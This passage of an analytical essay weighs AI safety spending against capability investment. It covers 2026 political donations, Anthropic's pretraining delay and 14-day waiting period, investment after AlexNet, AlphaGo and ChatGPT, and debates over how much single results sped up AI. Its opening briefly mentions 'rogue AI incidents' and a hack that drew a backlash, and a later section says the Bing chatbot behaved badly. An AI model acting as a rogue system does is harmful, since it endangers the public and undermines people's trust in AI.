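By mid-October 2026, Leading the Future was struggling. It reported no new donations for the previous quarter, and Brockman had withdrawn a $25 million gift after protests from OpenAI's staff (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). Meanwhile, groups that favour AI safety were raising more. Tomorrow Together announced $4 million in spending. Public First, which Anthropic backs, gave another $3 million to a super PAC supporting Scott Wiener, a Californian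 politician who has long worked on AI safety bills.

Hashim and Irwin think Leading the Future's biggest mistake was failing to foresee the rogue AI incidents and the backlash against them. Voters who wanted regulation made its position untenable. But they also describe safety donors, including staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, mobilising specifically to oppose Leading the Future. So some of the safety money was a response to Leading the Future's money, and might have appeared without any hack.

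These sums are also weak evidence of lasting commitment. A campaign donation is meant to affect one election, and the donor has to decide whether to give again two years later. If the 2026 donors give similar amounts in 2028, that will be much better evidence.

### How much Anthropic slowed down

By the end of November, Anthropic had made two promises that placed a burden on it. In one, made in September, it said it would give outside evaluators roughly the access of an employee to check whether it was keeping its safety commitments. The evaluators had started work inside the company by November, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). OpenAI's pledge of computing power had no such check, and the public learned of its failure only because insiders talked to a reporter.

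The other promise was about speed. Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. As an experiment, the company will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on making AI more capable. Amodei would like the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

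The six-week delay will probably have very little effect on when dangerous AI arrives. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the delay postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days in a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because only the pretraining stops, while Anthropic's researchers and its competitors keep improving their methods.

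The waiting period does more, if Anthropic keeps to it. Lifland expects a 14-day wait to delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the same group's model separately and found that a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 37 days. Even a 60-day wait adds only about four months, because researchers can carry on with the previous model, which is nearly as good. The two estimates are not independent, and any model of a process that hasn't happened yet involves a lot of guesswork. Still, 37 days is about a tenth of a year, and Amodei argued for slowing down on the grounds that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

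Amodei called the waiting period a small first step. The mathematician Olle Häggström was more critical. He had compared the September essay to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon proposing to slow from 90 km/h to 50. In Häggström (2026), *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he decided this was too generous and changed the 50 to 85. Investors did not seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, though they may have risen for other reasons.

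The delay still has some value, because a company that has practised waiting may find it easier to wait longer. That is one reason Lifland welcomed the 14 days. But Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had already told Nolan in September that he wanted something the summer's pauses lacked: predictable slowdowns that outsiders could verify across all the leading companies, instead of decisions each company makes as it goes along.

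### Why there is no rate of decay

The Superalignment team shows that a company can make a large public commitment to safety at the height of a surge and abandon it within a year. Knowing how often that happens would help funders decide how much to discount each new promise.

Two surges are too few to estimate what share of commitments lapse within a year. Of three commitments made in 2023 (OpenAI's Superalignment team, Britain's institute and Bengio's change of research), only the Superalignment team had ended within a year. Even if these three were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the share that lapse would run from about 1% to 91%. They are not a random sample, because people remember the Superalignment team for its public collapse, while a small university group that went back to computer vision in 2024 would not have made the news.

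The promises also differ too much to average. A signature can't lapse, a research team can lose its budget, and a government institute can survive under a new name with somewhat different work. Whether the British institute fully survived depends on how much importance one gives to the word "safety" in its original name.

The commitments made in 2026 are too recent to show whether they will last. In early December, the hack was less than five months old and the training delay had been public for five days. These commitments will also make those from 2023 harder to study, because anyone who had lost interest by 2025 and returned after the Hugging Face hack now looks as if they never left. To estimate how often commitments last, someone would have to list promises as people make them, including obscure ones, and check the same list every year. Anthropic's training delay could go on the list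 now, with a first check in January.

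## Money and people drawn into building more capable AI

The most expensive safety promise an AI company made in 2023 lapsed within a year. Companies' commitments to building more capable AI have lasted much better and are hundreds of times larger. Some of that money followed the same results that alarmed Hinton and Bengio, so anyone who credits those results with the growth of safety research also has to count this spending as a drawback.

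### Google's purchases

In December 2012, about two months after AlexNet won its contest, Hinton, Krizhevsky and Sutskever auctioned a company that had no products and no staff except the three of them. Google won with a bid of $44 million, against Microsoft, the Chinese search company Baidu and a small London company called DeepMind, according to the journalist Cade Metz's *Genius Makers* (2021). This is an unusually clear case of one result attracting money, because the bidders could only have wanted the people behind it.

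Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, a month after the Atari paper, for a reported $400 million to $650 million. The paper can't have started the negotiations, because a month is too short and Facebook had reportedly tried to buy DeepMind in 2013. But Google's executives had presumably seen the system before the public did, and when Google co-founder Larry Page discussed the purchase at TED that March, he played a video of the program learning Atari games. The Atari result was probably a large part of the attraction. Google was already recruiting neural network researchers, so it might still have bought DeepMind without the Atari result, perhaps later or for less.

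### AlphaGo and China's 2017 plan

Many writers credit AlphaGo with a much bigger effect on the Chinese government. In July 2017, China's State Council published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. This was sixteen months after AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol and two months after it beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie. The plan set a target of a trillion yuan (about $150 billion) for the core AI industry.

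The evidence for the link is mostly testimony. Two professors who had advised the government on AI told The New York Times in 2017 that the Lee Sedol match had deeply impressed Chinese politicians. The investor Kai-Fu Lee called AlphaGo China's "Sputnik moment" in his 2018 book *AI Superpowers*. Officials also stopped Chinese media from broadcasting the Ke Jie match live, though that may have had more to do with Google, whose search engine China blocks.

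But the Chinese government had made AI one of eleven priority areas in its "Internet Plus" policy of July 2015, before the match. It released a three-year AI plan in May 2016, only two months after AlphaGo's win, so officials had probably begun drafting it before the match. The Obama administration published its own AI strategy that October, which gave China another reason to hurry. AlphaGo probably made AI a higher priority, but China would very likely have published some national plan without it.

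Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* cites an estimate that Chinese government guidance funds, which invest public money in favoured industries, put $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. That period starts sixteen years before the match, so the total can't show whether spending rose afterwards.

### How companies responded to ChatGPT

Three weeks after ChatGPT's release, The New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". Google moved teams onto chatbots, announced a rival called Bard in February 2023 and merged its two main AI laboratories in April. Google already had a comparable language model, LaMDA, which it had held back partly to protect its reputation, but after ChatGPT, waiting looked riskier than releasing it.

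Anthropic finished an early version of Claude in the summer of 2022 but did not release it until March 2023. It says it held the model back to avoid speeding up a race. Once OpenAI had started the race, Anthropic could no longer prevent it by waiting. So a capability result can increase capability work by removing a reason for restraint, even if nobody learns anything new about AI.

Microsoft announced a new investment in OpenAI on 23 January 2023, less than eight weeks after ChatGPT came out. The press put it at $10 billion. The Wall Street Journal had reported in October 2022 that the two companies were in advanced talks about new money. ChatGPT therefore did not start the talks, though it may have increased the sum or hurried the signing.

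Microsoft's first investment in OpenAI, of $1 billion in 2019, is a better documented case of a capability result attracting money. That June, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, sent the chief executive, Satya Nadella, an email that became public years later in an American antitrust case against Google. Scott admitted that he had been dismissive of the leading AI laboratories while they were competing to win games, but language models changed his mind. Google had built one called BERT, and Microsoft needed about six months to train its own copy because its computing infrastructure wasn't good enough. Scott wrote that he got "very, very worried" as he looked into the gap. Nadella forwarded the email to his finance chief to explain why he wanted to do the deal, and Microsoft announced the investment the next month.

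Scott's email is stronger evidence than most of what worried researchers have said about themselves, because he wrote it before the decision and didn't intend it for the public.

### Investment before and after ChatGPT

Given the alarm at Google, one would expect spending to have jumped in 2023. Mostly it didn't.

| Year | Private investment in AI companies worldwide | Alphabet's capital spending | Meta's capital spending |
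|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $113.0 billion | $31.5 billion | $32.0 billion |
| 2023 | $104.3 billion | $32.3 billion | $28.1 billion |
| 2024 | $151.5 billion | about $53 billion | about $39 billion |
| 2025 | $344.7 billion | $91.5 billion | $72.2 billion |
| 2026 (plans) | no total yet | $195–205 billion | $135–145 billion |

Capital spending is what a company pays for things that last, which for Alphabet (Google's parent) and Meta mostly means data centres and the machines inside them. The investment column comes from Stanford HAI. The companies' figures for 2022 and 2023 come from their own results, Alphabet (2024) and Meta (2024). Those for 2024 and 2025 come from Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*, a yearly review by the analyst Charles Fitzgerald, or follow from its growth rates. (Stanford HAI puts Google's 2025 capital spending above $150 billion, which doesn't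 fit the other figures.)

Private investment in AI peaked at $145 billion in 2021, then fell in 2022 and again in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. Total corporate investment in AI, which also includes takeovers, share listings and minority stakes, was $253 billion in both 2022 and 2024.

On 1 February 2023, during Google's code red, Meta (2023) cut its planned capital spending for the year from $34–37 billion to $30–33 billion. Mark Zuckerberg had declared a "Year of Efficiency", and the company was switching to a cheaper data centre design that could run both AI and non-AI work. Alphabet laid off staff and kept its capital spending almost flat.

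ChatGPT is very unlikely to have discouraged investment, although a before-and-after comparison that stopped at the end of 2023 would suggest it did. Interest rates had risen steeply, and technology companies were cutting back after expanding too fast in the pandemic. Data centres also take a long time to build. Alphabet's capital spending in the last quarter of 2023 was 45% higher than a year earlier, and according to Platformonomics, Google took more than a year after ChatGPT's release to accelerate in earnest. Microsoft, which knew OpenAI's work best, moved first, raising its capital spending by 45% in 2023, while Amazon's cloud division made an unprecedented cut.

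The yearly totals also don't show that companies whose overall spending hardly changed were buying AI chips instead of ordinary servers. Nvidia makes most of the specialised chips that train and run AI models. In its financial year to January 2024, it sold $47.5 billion of data centre products, more than three times as much as the year before. Those sales had grown by 58% and 41% in the two previous years. At either rate they would have reached $21–24 billion, so about half of the actual figure was above the trend. ChatGPT probably didn't cause all of that excess, because Nvidia had just launched a faster and much more expensive chip, the H100.

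Xinhua reported that on 17 November 2026 Nvidia announced quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, double that of a year earlier. Its revenue in the last full quarter before ChatGPT's release was $5.9 billion.

The big buyers' total spending has long since caught up. According to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and planned to spend $720–740 billion over the year. Their free cash flow, the money left from running the business after capital spending, fell by 70% in a year, and it was negative that quarter for Amazon, Google and Meta. They still expected to spend more in 2027. S&P Global (2026) reported in July that Alphabet had raised its plan for the year by $15 billion, well above what analysts expected.

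Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has defended spending like this by saying that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting", as quoted by Silicon Canals. If every competitor reasons this way, a rival's impressive model gives them a reason to spend before customers have asked for anything.

### How much of the spending to blame on the results

Published growth rates can make the AI results look more influential than they were. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* finds that capital spending by the same four companies and Oracle has grown by 70% a year since GPT-4. That period starts in spring 2023, when spending was at a low point, which makes the growth look steep. Alphabet's and Meta's combined spending grew by 65% a year from 2023 to 2025, but by only 37% a year from 2022 to 2025. The large cloud companies'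 total spending grew at almost the same rate over those three years, from $158 billion to $411 billion, according to a broker's figures in Compare the Cloud's *Oracle leads hyperscaler CapEx surge with 431% infrastructure spend growth since 2022*.

Spending was also rising before ChatGPT. Meta's rose by two-thirds, from about $19 billion in 2021 to $32 billion in 2022. Epoch AI fitted its trend only to figures from the second quarter of 2023 onwards, so its growth rate can't show that anything changed when GPT-4 came out.

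The reasons to spend more on AI were also growing before ChatGPT. Chips had been improving for decades. In January 2020, OpenAI researchers published evidence that language models improve predictably with more data and computing power, which gave anyone who believed it a reason to buy chips even before seeing an impressive chatbot. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, so a much larger model was coming whether or not the company released ChatGPT. ChatGPT probably mattered mainly because it convinced many boards and investors at once that they should spend more.

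Since about 2024, customer demand has attracted much of the money. By early 2026 OpenAI's revenue was running at $25 billion a year and Anthropic's at $19 billion, according to Stanford HAI. Progress in capabilities caused that demand, but useful products matter more here than surprising demonstrations. The mathematical results of 2026 amazed people, but very little data centre spending is for proving theorems.

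### Share prices and venture capital

Financial studies can look at a few weeks instead of several years, which removes confounders that change slowly, like the price of chips. In *Generative AI and Firm Values* (2023), Andrea Eisfeldt, Gregor Schubert and Miao Ben Zhang used the occupations of each American listed company's staff to estimate its exposure, meaning how much of its work a language model could do. Just after ChatGPT's release, shares in the most exposed companies outperformed shares in the least exposed by about 0.4 percentage points a day, which would add up to roughly 4% over ten trading days.

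Investors may have been reacting to ChatGPT, or something else that December, such as changing expectations about interest rates, may have favoured the same companies. A ban in Italy helps distinguish between these explanations. In *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (2023), Jeremy Bertomeu and colleagues found that more exposed Italian companies returned about 9% less than less exposed ones during the four weeks in spring 2023 when Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT without warning. World interest rates can't easily explain that gap, because the ban was a surprise and applied only in Italy. Still, 9% seems a lot for a short ban that users could evade by disguising their location.

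These studies measure what investors thought AI would do for companies that use it, not investment in building it. A 4% rise in a law firm's shares, for example, doesn't mean that more money went into training bigger models. The method also assumes that investors understood the news when it arrived, but some took six months. Nvidia's shares rose by 24% in one day in May 2023, when it forecast quarterly sales of $11 billion and analysts had expected about $7 billion.

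Venture funding allows a rougher comparison, between start-ups in generative AI (systems that produce content such as text and images) and the rest of the field. The 2024 edition of Stanford's index reported that private investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, even though private investment in AI as a whole fell. This growth looks like an effect of ChatGPT, but the figures may overstate that effect. Microsoft's reported $10 billion deal was under discussion before ChatGPT came out, and would make up two-fifths of the total if the index counted it in full. Start-ups could also relabel themselves as generative AI companies, just as authors could start calling their papers safety research.

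By 2025, relabelling could explain only a small part of the growth. Generative AI companies raised $170.9 billion that year, more than three times the 2024 total, and 28 AI funding rounds exceeded $1 billion.

### People who went to build AI

Some people who feared powerful AI responded by founding companies to build it. Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's founders, said in 2011 that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century". DeepMind's founders reportedly insisted on an ethics board when Google bought the company. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Altman, Musk and others founded OpenAI that December. The Atari result helped bring about Google's purchase of DeepMind, so it may also have contributed indirectly to OpenAI's founding.

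Anthropic's founders left OpenAI. Several of them had built GPT-3 or studied how language models improve with size, and their own results led them to expect powerful AI soon.

Some of the money for building more capable AI came from safety donors. The *Timeline of AI safety* records that Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. In 2022, a team from FTX and its sister company led an investment round in Anthropic. FTX put in about $500 million, several times what its foundation had committed to all causes by that summer.

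Programmes that train safety researchers could also supply capability teams, though the available figures suggest that few graduates join them. When MATS surveyed its alumni in 2024, 78% said they were working on alignment, either in a job or independently, and 1.4% said they were working on capabilities. Not everyone replied, and alumni who had gone on to build products might have been reluctant to tell MATS. Alumni also classified their own work, and a graduate who trains a company's chatbot to follow instructions could honestly call that alignment.

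Capability work pays more than safety work. In June 2025 Altman said that Meta had offered some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million, while the safety organisation METR has struggled to fill posts that pay about $500,000 a year.

Mathematicians are the newest group to move into building more capable AI. In May 2025 the number theorist Ken Ono attended a meeting in Berkeley where mathematicians tried to invent problems that an OpenAI model could not solve. The model took about ten minutes to solve one of his, which he considered a good problem for a doctoral student. By the end of the year he had joined Axiom, a start-up that builds AI to do mathematics. This timing is consistent with the model's performance drawing him into capability work, but Ono had once mentored Axiom's founder, so he might have joined anyway.

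Alpöge, of the Riemann proof, is the best-known mathematician at an AI company. He had already announced in July 2026 that an Anthropic model had disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old problem that hundreds of mathematicians had failed to settle (Center for AI Safety, *AISN #77*). His case is evidence of a wake-up effect only if an earlier result drew him to Anthropic, and he may have joined because he wanted to help produce such results. Jacob Tsimerman reacted to the same progress differently. In an interview earlier that year, he predicted that AI would make mathematics "not a profession anymore", and he is now starting the institute that aims to bring mathematicians into safety research.

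Academic researchers have moved into AI about as fast as companies have. The Prompt Index's *The ChatGPT Effect on AI Research Networks* summarises a study by Shama Magnur and Mayank Kejriwal of preprints in arXiv's AI category. Papers written entirely by company researchers rose from 822 in 2022 to 2,594 in 2025, but the total number of papers also tripled, so their share stayed just under 6%. Magnur and Kejriwal could not identify employers for over a third of the 2025 papers, and companies have become more secretive, so the number of company researchers may have grown faster than these figures suggest.

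### Why a company's safety staff are hard to classify

The *Timeline of AI safety* lists Anthropic among the new "AI safety organizations" of 2021, but most of the investors who have since valued it at $1.5 trillion were presumably backing its products rather than its safety research. McAleese's staff count sensibly includes only the company's safety researchers, though their work often serves its products as well as safety.

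Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a way of training a model on people's judgements of its answers, is the usual example of safety research that also contributed to AI products. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, several of whom were worried about safety, published an influential version in 2017. They wanted to teach AI systems goals that are too complicated to write down. OpenAI later used RLHF to turn a model that only continued text into ChatGPT. A researcher who improved the method in 2021 was doing both alignment research and product development.

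Other safety work also helps companies build or sell more capable AI. A test for dangerous abilities shows engineers what their model can't do yet. A respected safety team helps a company sell to hospitals and recruit people who would otherwise refuse to work on powerful AI. But outsiders usually can't study a model before its release, so some of the most useful safety research may be possible only inside a company. To judge whether a particular job does more for safety or for capability, one would have to know what the company would have done without that person.

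Whether a company's funding is counted as safety or capabilities can change the totals enormously. Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence reportedly raised $2 billion in April 2025, almost six times as much as Coefficient Giving's AI safety portfolio for the whole year. The company says it wants to build a superintelligence and make it safe, so one could defend either label. Investment data don't settle the question, because Stanford HAI's largest category, at $143.2 billion in 2025, combines AI infrastructure, models, research and governance.

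### How safety's share can rise while the gap widens

Coefficient Giving's grants and the four largest companies' capital spending are imperfect measures of the money going into AI safety and into building more capable AI, respectively, but figures for both are available for the last three years.

| Year | Four companies' capital spending | Coefficient Giving's AI safety portfolio | Ratio | Gap |
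|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $251 billion | $168 million | about 1,490 to 1 | $251 billion |
| 2025 | $416 billion | $351 million | about 1,190 to 1 | $416 billion |
| 2026 (plans) | $720–740 billion | over $1 billion | about 730 to 1 | about $730 billion |

The ratio halved in two years because safety grants grew sixfold while capital spending roughly tripled, but the gap in dollars still nearly tripled. When one sum is a thousand times larger than another, each percentage point of growth adds a thousand times as much money to it. To stop the gap from widening in 2026, Coefficient Giving would have had to match the companies' increase of about $314 billion, which is 900 times what it spent on AI safety in 2025.

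If both sums kept growing at these rates, safety grants would catch up in about 18 years, and the gap would widen for roughly the first 17 of them. (This couldn't actually happen, since the companies' capital spending would exceed the size of today's world economy within ten years.)

The conference papers show the same pattern. Safety papers rose from 1.0% of the total in 2022 to 6.1% in 2025, but other papers outnumbered them by about 10,800 in 2025, up from about 4,900 in 2022.

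Much of the capital spending isn't capability work. The research firm CreditSights estimates that about 75% of it in 2026 is for AI, according to Silicon Canals. Epoch AI thinks most AI computing power probably doesn't go to the leading AI companies, and those companies use much of their share to answer customers' questions instead of training new models. The grants also undercount safety spending, since they leave out governments, other donors and the companies' own safety teams. But even if only a tenth of the capital spending counted and true safety spending were three times the grants, capability spending would still be about 24 times safety spending in 2026.

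The choice of measure affects whether safety's share of funding appears to rise or fall more than it affects how large the gap is. Private investment in AI companies was about 900 times Coefficient Giving's AI safety spending in 2024 and about 980 times in 2025. By this measure, safety's share fell slightly in 2025, even though safety grants doubled that year.

If every new model needs its own tests and safeguards, safety work has to keep pace with the number of models, and the ratio of safety work to capabilities work is the better guide. But researchers may instead have a fixed list of problems to solve before AI becomes dangerous. In that case, the amount they can finish in time matters most, and extra capabilities spending gives them less time. Even if the safety field grew sixfold, it might not finish the list if the deadline moved from 2040 to 2030.

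The dollar gap matters most for research that needs models as powerful as the leading ones. The cost of building such a model rises with the companies' spending, and even a funder with a billion dollars a year can't afford to compete, so independent researchers have to ask the companies for access.

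## Estimates of the net effect, and the case for showing capabilities on purpose

Hardly anyone has tried to estimate how much a single AI result shortened the time left for safety work. The best attempt is an argument in the comments under a blog post, a couple of months after ChatGPT came out. Paul Christiano had written the post to defend his work on RLHF at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, thought this work had made ChatGPT a success and so sped up a dangerous race. Both said they were guessing, but they wrote down their assumptions, so readers can find the ones they disagreed about.

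### The cost of ChatGPT in weeks

Habryka argued that RLHF was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had set Google and Microsoft racing each other. He put the effect at about $10 billion of extra investment in capability work. Christiano at first found this totally unreasonable. He thought ChatGPT spread because it was free and easy to use, and because people had missed most of the progress since GPT-3. He argued that they would have noticed that progress sooner or later, probably when GPT-4 came out.

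It turned out that they had different totals in mind. Habryka was counting everything that anyone spent on AI, including what Google and Microsoft spent internally, which he guessed was $200–500 billion in 2023. Ten billion is only 2–5% of that, and Christiano said he could probably agree. (Another commenter thought the total was inflated. At $300,000 a head, plus twice as much again for equipment, $50 billion would pay for about 55,000 people at a single company. Stanford's figure for corporate investment in 2022, $253 billion, is inside Habryka's range.)

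Christiano and Habryka still disagreed about how much the money sped up AGI. Christiano estimated that raising total investment by 2–5% would bring AGI forward by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. Overall, he guessed that AGI would have come one to four weeks later if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT. Habryka put that delay at 8 to 16 weeks.

Much of the difference comes from where each thought the money went. Habryka expected a good part of it to go directly into building AGI, and guessed that ChatGPT's $10 billion would speed up progress three to five times as much as other money in AI. Multiplying Christiano's one to two weeks by three to five gives 3 to 10 weeks. Habryka got the rest from the chance that ChatGPT had changed the race itself. He considered Microsoft and Google less careful than the leading laboratories at the time, and thought AI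 would be much harder to regulate with both companies committed to it.

They also disagreed about replaceability, meaning how soon somebody else would have done the same thing. Christiano thought that the OpenAI team behind ChatGPT would have built something equally good without his research. Habryka was unconvinced, because the team's leader, John Schulman, was himself motivated by safety. Habryka wanted examples of RLHF teams at companies unconnected to Christiano's circle. He also recalled that Christiano had once thought RLHF unlikely to matter much commercially, because otherwise capability researchers would already be working on it. If Habryka remembered correctly, ChatGPT is a good example of how such reasoning can fail.

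Replaceability also limits how large the effect can have been. If GPT-4, which came out 15 weeks after ChatGPT, would have caused the same rush, ChatGPT brought the rush forward by about 15 weeks. It brought AGI forward by less, because chips and research were improving during those weeks anyway. To bring AGI forward by 16 weeks, ChatGPT must have done something that GPT-4 would not have done later, such as drawing in a competitor that would otherwise have stayed out. Google is not a convincing example, since it already had a comparable model and was holding it back. So the top of Habryka's range looks too high unless GPT-4 would have attracted much less attention without ChatGPT before it, which is possible.

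### Why effects can add up to more than the total

Christiano also objected to the $10 billion figure on the grounds that if ChatGPT changed AI investment by that much, then presumably so did GPT-3, GPT-4, the existence of OpenAI, Google's early decision not to build bigger models, and a dozen other things. Together they would explain far more variation in AI investment than there is.

Habryka accepted this test and tried to meet it. He guessed that investment varies by about 50% from year to year, and that half of the variation depends on which products take off. Products would then account for $50–125 billion of the variation, and ChatGPT's $10 billion would be 8–20% of that. He thought this share was reasonable for the biggest AI product in years.

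Christiano then corrected the arithmetic in Habryka's favour. For independent causes, it is variances that add up to the total, and effect sizes don't. The variance is the square of the standard deviation, which is roughly how far a quantity typically strays from its average:

σ² (total) = σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σₙ²

If AI investment has a standard deviation of $100 billion, its variance is 10,000 in squared billions. A cause that moves investment by $10 billion in either direction contributes only 100 to that variance, so there could be as many as a hundred such causes. Adding up effect sizes would allow only ten, but it ignores the way causes that raise investment largely cancel out those that lower it.

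Habryka's numbers look much more modest after this correction. If his 50% is a standard deviation and products account for half of the variance, ChatGPT's $10 billion is between 0.3% and 2% of the products' share, instead of 8–20%. The $10 billion figure may still be wrong, but nobody can rule it out by listing other things that mattered as much. The causes are also not really independent, since one company made GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4, and each built on the last.

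A separate question is how much of ChatGPT's effect was due to RLHF. The question is awkward because RLHF began as safety research. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, released in February 2023, provided an accidental test, since one plausible guess was that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. The chatbot behaved so badly that Habryka called it economically unviable. Another commenter replied that Microsoft had probably just trained it poorly, noting that it repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF did not.

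Christiano later guessed that during his time at OpenAI he had sped up the arrival of powerful AI by perhaps a few days. He thought he was among the 100 people who had done most to speed up AI, though not among the top ten.

None of these estimates subtracts any benefit. Christiano wrote in the same footnote that "accelerating a ChatGPT-style wakeup by a week is not a major cost", and that it might even be good. Another commenter suggested that sudden breakthroughs could help by frightening ordinary people into supporting regulation, and that Microsoft and Google might welcome rules that small competitors could not afford to follow. Neither man estimated how far such benefits would offset the lost weeks, which a full estimate of the net effect would have to do.

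### Trading early days for late ones

Christiano also argues that some acceleration is offset by slower progress later. His argument depends on the idea of an overhang, which is progress that would be easy to make but that nobody has made yet. If people underestimate what AI can do, they invest too little and the easy improvements pile up. When they realise their mistake, they make all those improvements at once, and AI advances abruptly at a time when it is already powerful. Investing earlier uses up the easy improvements sooner, which leaves fewer for later.

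He estimated this in mid-2023, when writing about agents built on language models. He guessed that if better agents speed up AI by one day now, half a day would be regained later. He also guessed that a day later, with very powerful AI to study, would be worth about two days now, because researchers could observe the dangerous behaviour directly and governments would be paying attention.

If r is the number of days that come back and v is the value of a late day measured in early days, then the person who speeds AI up by a day loses 1 and gains r × v. The trade breaks even when r × v = 1, which is exactly where Christiano's guesses of 0.5 and 2 put it. He was open to values of r from 0 to 0.9. This table gives the net result in early days for some other guesses:

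| Days that come back (r) | A late day is worth 1 early day | 2 early days | 4 early days |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −1.5 | −2 | −3 |
| 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.25 | −0.75 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | +1 |
| 0.9 | −0.1 | +0.8 | +2.6 |

The answer is very sensitive to both guesses, so somebody who is unsure about either one can't know whether the trade is good. Christiano was ambivalent about speeding up agents. He leaned towards thinking it was good on balance, partly because he expected agents to be a safe kind of AI, but he strongly discouraged anyone from doing it for the sake of safety. Powerful AI still arrives 1 − r days sooner in every row of the table.

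The top row is there because r can be negative. Christiano reasoned that r must average zero across all kinds of progress, because speeding up every kind by a day would make AI arrive exactly a day sooner, with no later slowdown to offset the gain. He thought r was positive for software, where a late investor can quickly catch up, but well below zero for more and better chips. A company can get a quick boost by buying up the existing chips, but then it has to wait for chipmakers to produce more and then to build new factories.

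This makes the argument hard to apply to ChatGPT. Christiano's 0.5 was a guess about work on improving agents, which was then neglected, cheap software work. Much of the money that followed ChatGPT went into data centres and chips, and chipmakers expanded to meet the demand. By his reasoning, r for that money is probably lower than 0.5 and could be negative. The big companies expect to spend even more in 2027, so there is no sign yet of a slowdown that would offset the earlier speed-up.

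His best case for early investment is set much earlier, in 2012. If humanity had somehow trained GPT-4 that year for $250 million, using more researchers and worse computers, he thinks the world would be safer. Larger budgets would soon have become unaffordable, and progress would have been slower and easier to regulate. By 2023, however, he thought further acceleration was harmful on balance, because society had begun to prepare for AI in earnest, which made each day more useful, and the companies were going to scale up much further regardless.

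### What a late day is worth

The wake-up effect matters for the overhang argument because it helps determine v. If more people work on safety as AI gets more capable, late days are worth more than early ones. Christiano mentions an objection in a footnote, that nearly all useful policy research may come from altruists who would work just as hard on a distant danger as on a concrete one. He doesn't find this very plausible, because such research had grown in quantity, quality and relevance.

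The counts of people and papers support him on quantity. If a day is worth as much as the number of people working on safety that day, McAleese's figures make a day in 2025 worth 1.6 or 2.75 days in 2022, depending on which of his two counts for 2022 one uses. A day in 2025 was worth about 15 days in 2022 if we instead count safety papers at the three big conferences. The trade breaks even at an r of 0.62 if the ratio is 1.6, and at about 0.07 if it is 15. Neither count measures quality well, since ten times as many papers on chatbot attacks probably don't make a day ten times as valuable.

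The growth counts towards v only if it happened because AI became more capable. If the field would have grown over time anyway, speeding up AI means the field will be smaller when powerful AI arrives. So this argument for acceleration works only if the wake-up effect is real and large, and the evidence for that has the confounding problems described in earlier sections.

### Conjecture's objections

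Conjecture, an alignment company in London, replied to Christiano's defence of RLHF within weeks, in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023). The reply accepts that speeding up AI, like stealing, could sometimes be necessary, but asks for overwhelming evidence and not just a plausible story.

On replaceability, it argues that markets become efficient only when many well-informed people compete, and that few researchers were working at the cutting edge of machine learning before ChatGPT. What seems obvious to one researcher may not be obvious to others. And if every alignment researcher assumes that somebody else would soon have done the same work, their small accelerations will quickly add up.

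Conjecture also argues, less convincingly, that progress is exponential in its early stages, so a small push now brings disaster significantly closer. On an exponential curve, a one-off push brings every later level of capability forward by the same amount of time, however early the push comes. If some measure of capability doubles every year, a sudden gain of 2% brings all later levels forward by about ten days, whether it happens in 2023 or 2033, even though the absolute difference in capability keeps growing. To do more damage than that, the push has to raise the growth rate, for instance by attracting companies that stay in the race, which is what Habryka feared about ChatGPT.

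The reply to the overhang argument is better. In practice, using up an overhang means discovering new capabilities, and nobody has a theory of which ones are safe with which model. A capability that is harmless in GPT-3 might be harmful in GPT-4, and once people know about it, companies will build it into every later model. So a developer who uses up an overhang to avoid surprises takes a risk each time.

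Both sides cite chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning step by step before it answers. Conjecture says that for a few years hardly anyone knew about it outside a small circle around *AI Dungeon*, a text game based on OpenAI's models, and that this greatly slowed progress. Christiano says that several people discovered it independently within two months of GPT-3's release, and that it didn't spread because few people had access to GPT-3 and the method didn't yet work very well. If he is right, keeping quiet about it gained little time, since the method would have taken off anyway once models were good enough, whereas Conjecture's account implies that a little silence can gain a year or more.

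Conjecture's last point is that people have strong motives to look for arguments that capability work also helps safety, because the work brings them investment, prestige and publications. One group can also go ahead without asking anyone else. These motives are a good reason to be suspicious of such arguments, including those made by people who work at AI companies, but we can't use them to determine whether r × v is above or below 1.

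### Demonstrations meant to persuade

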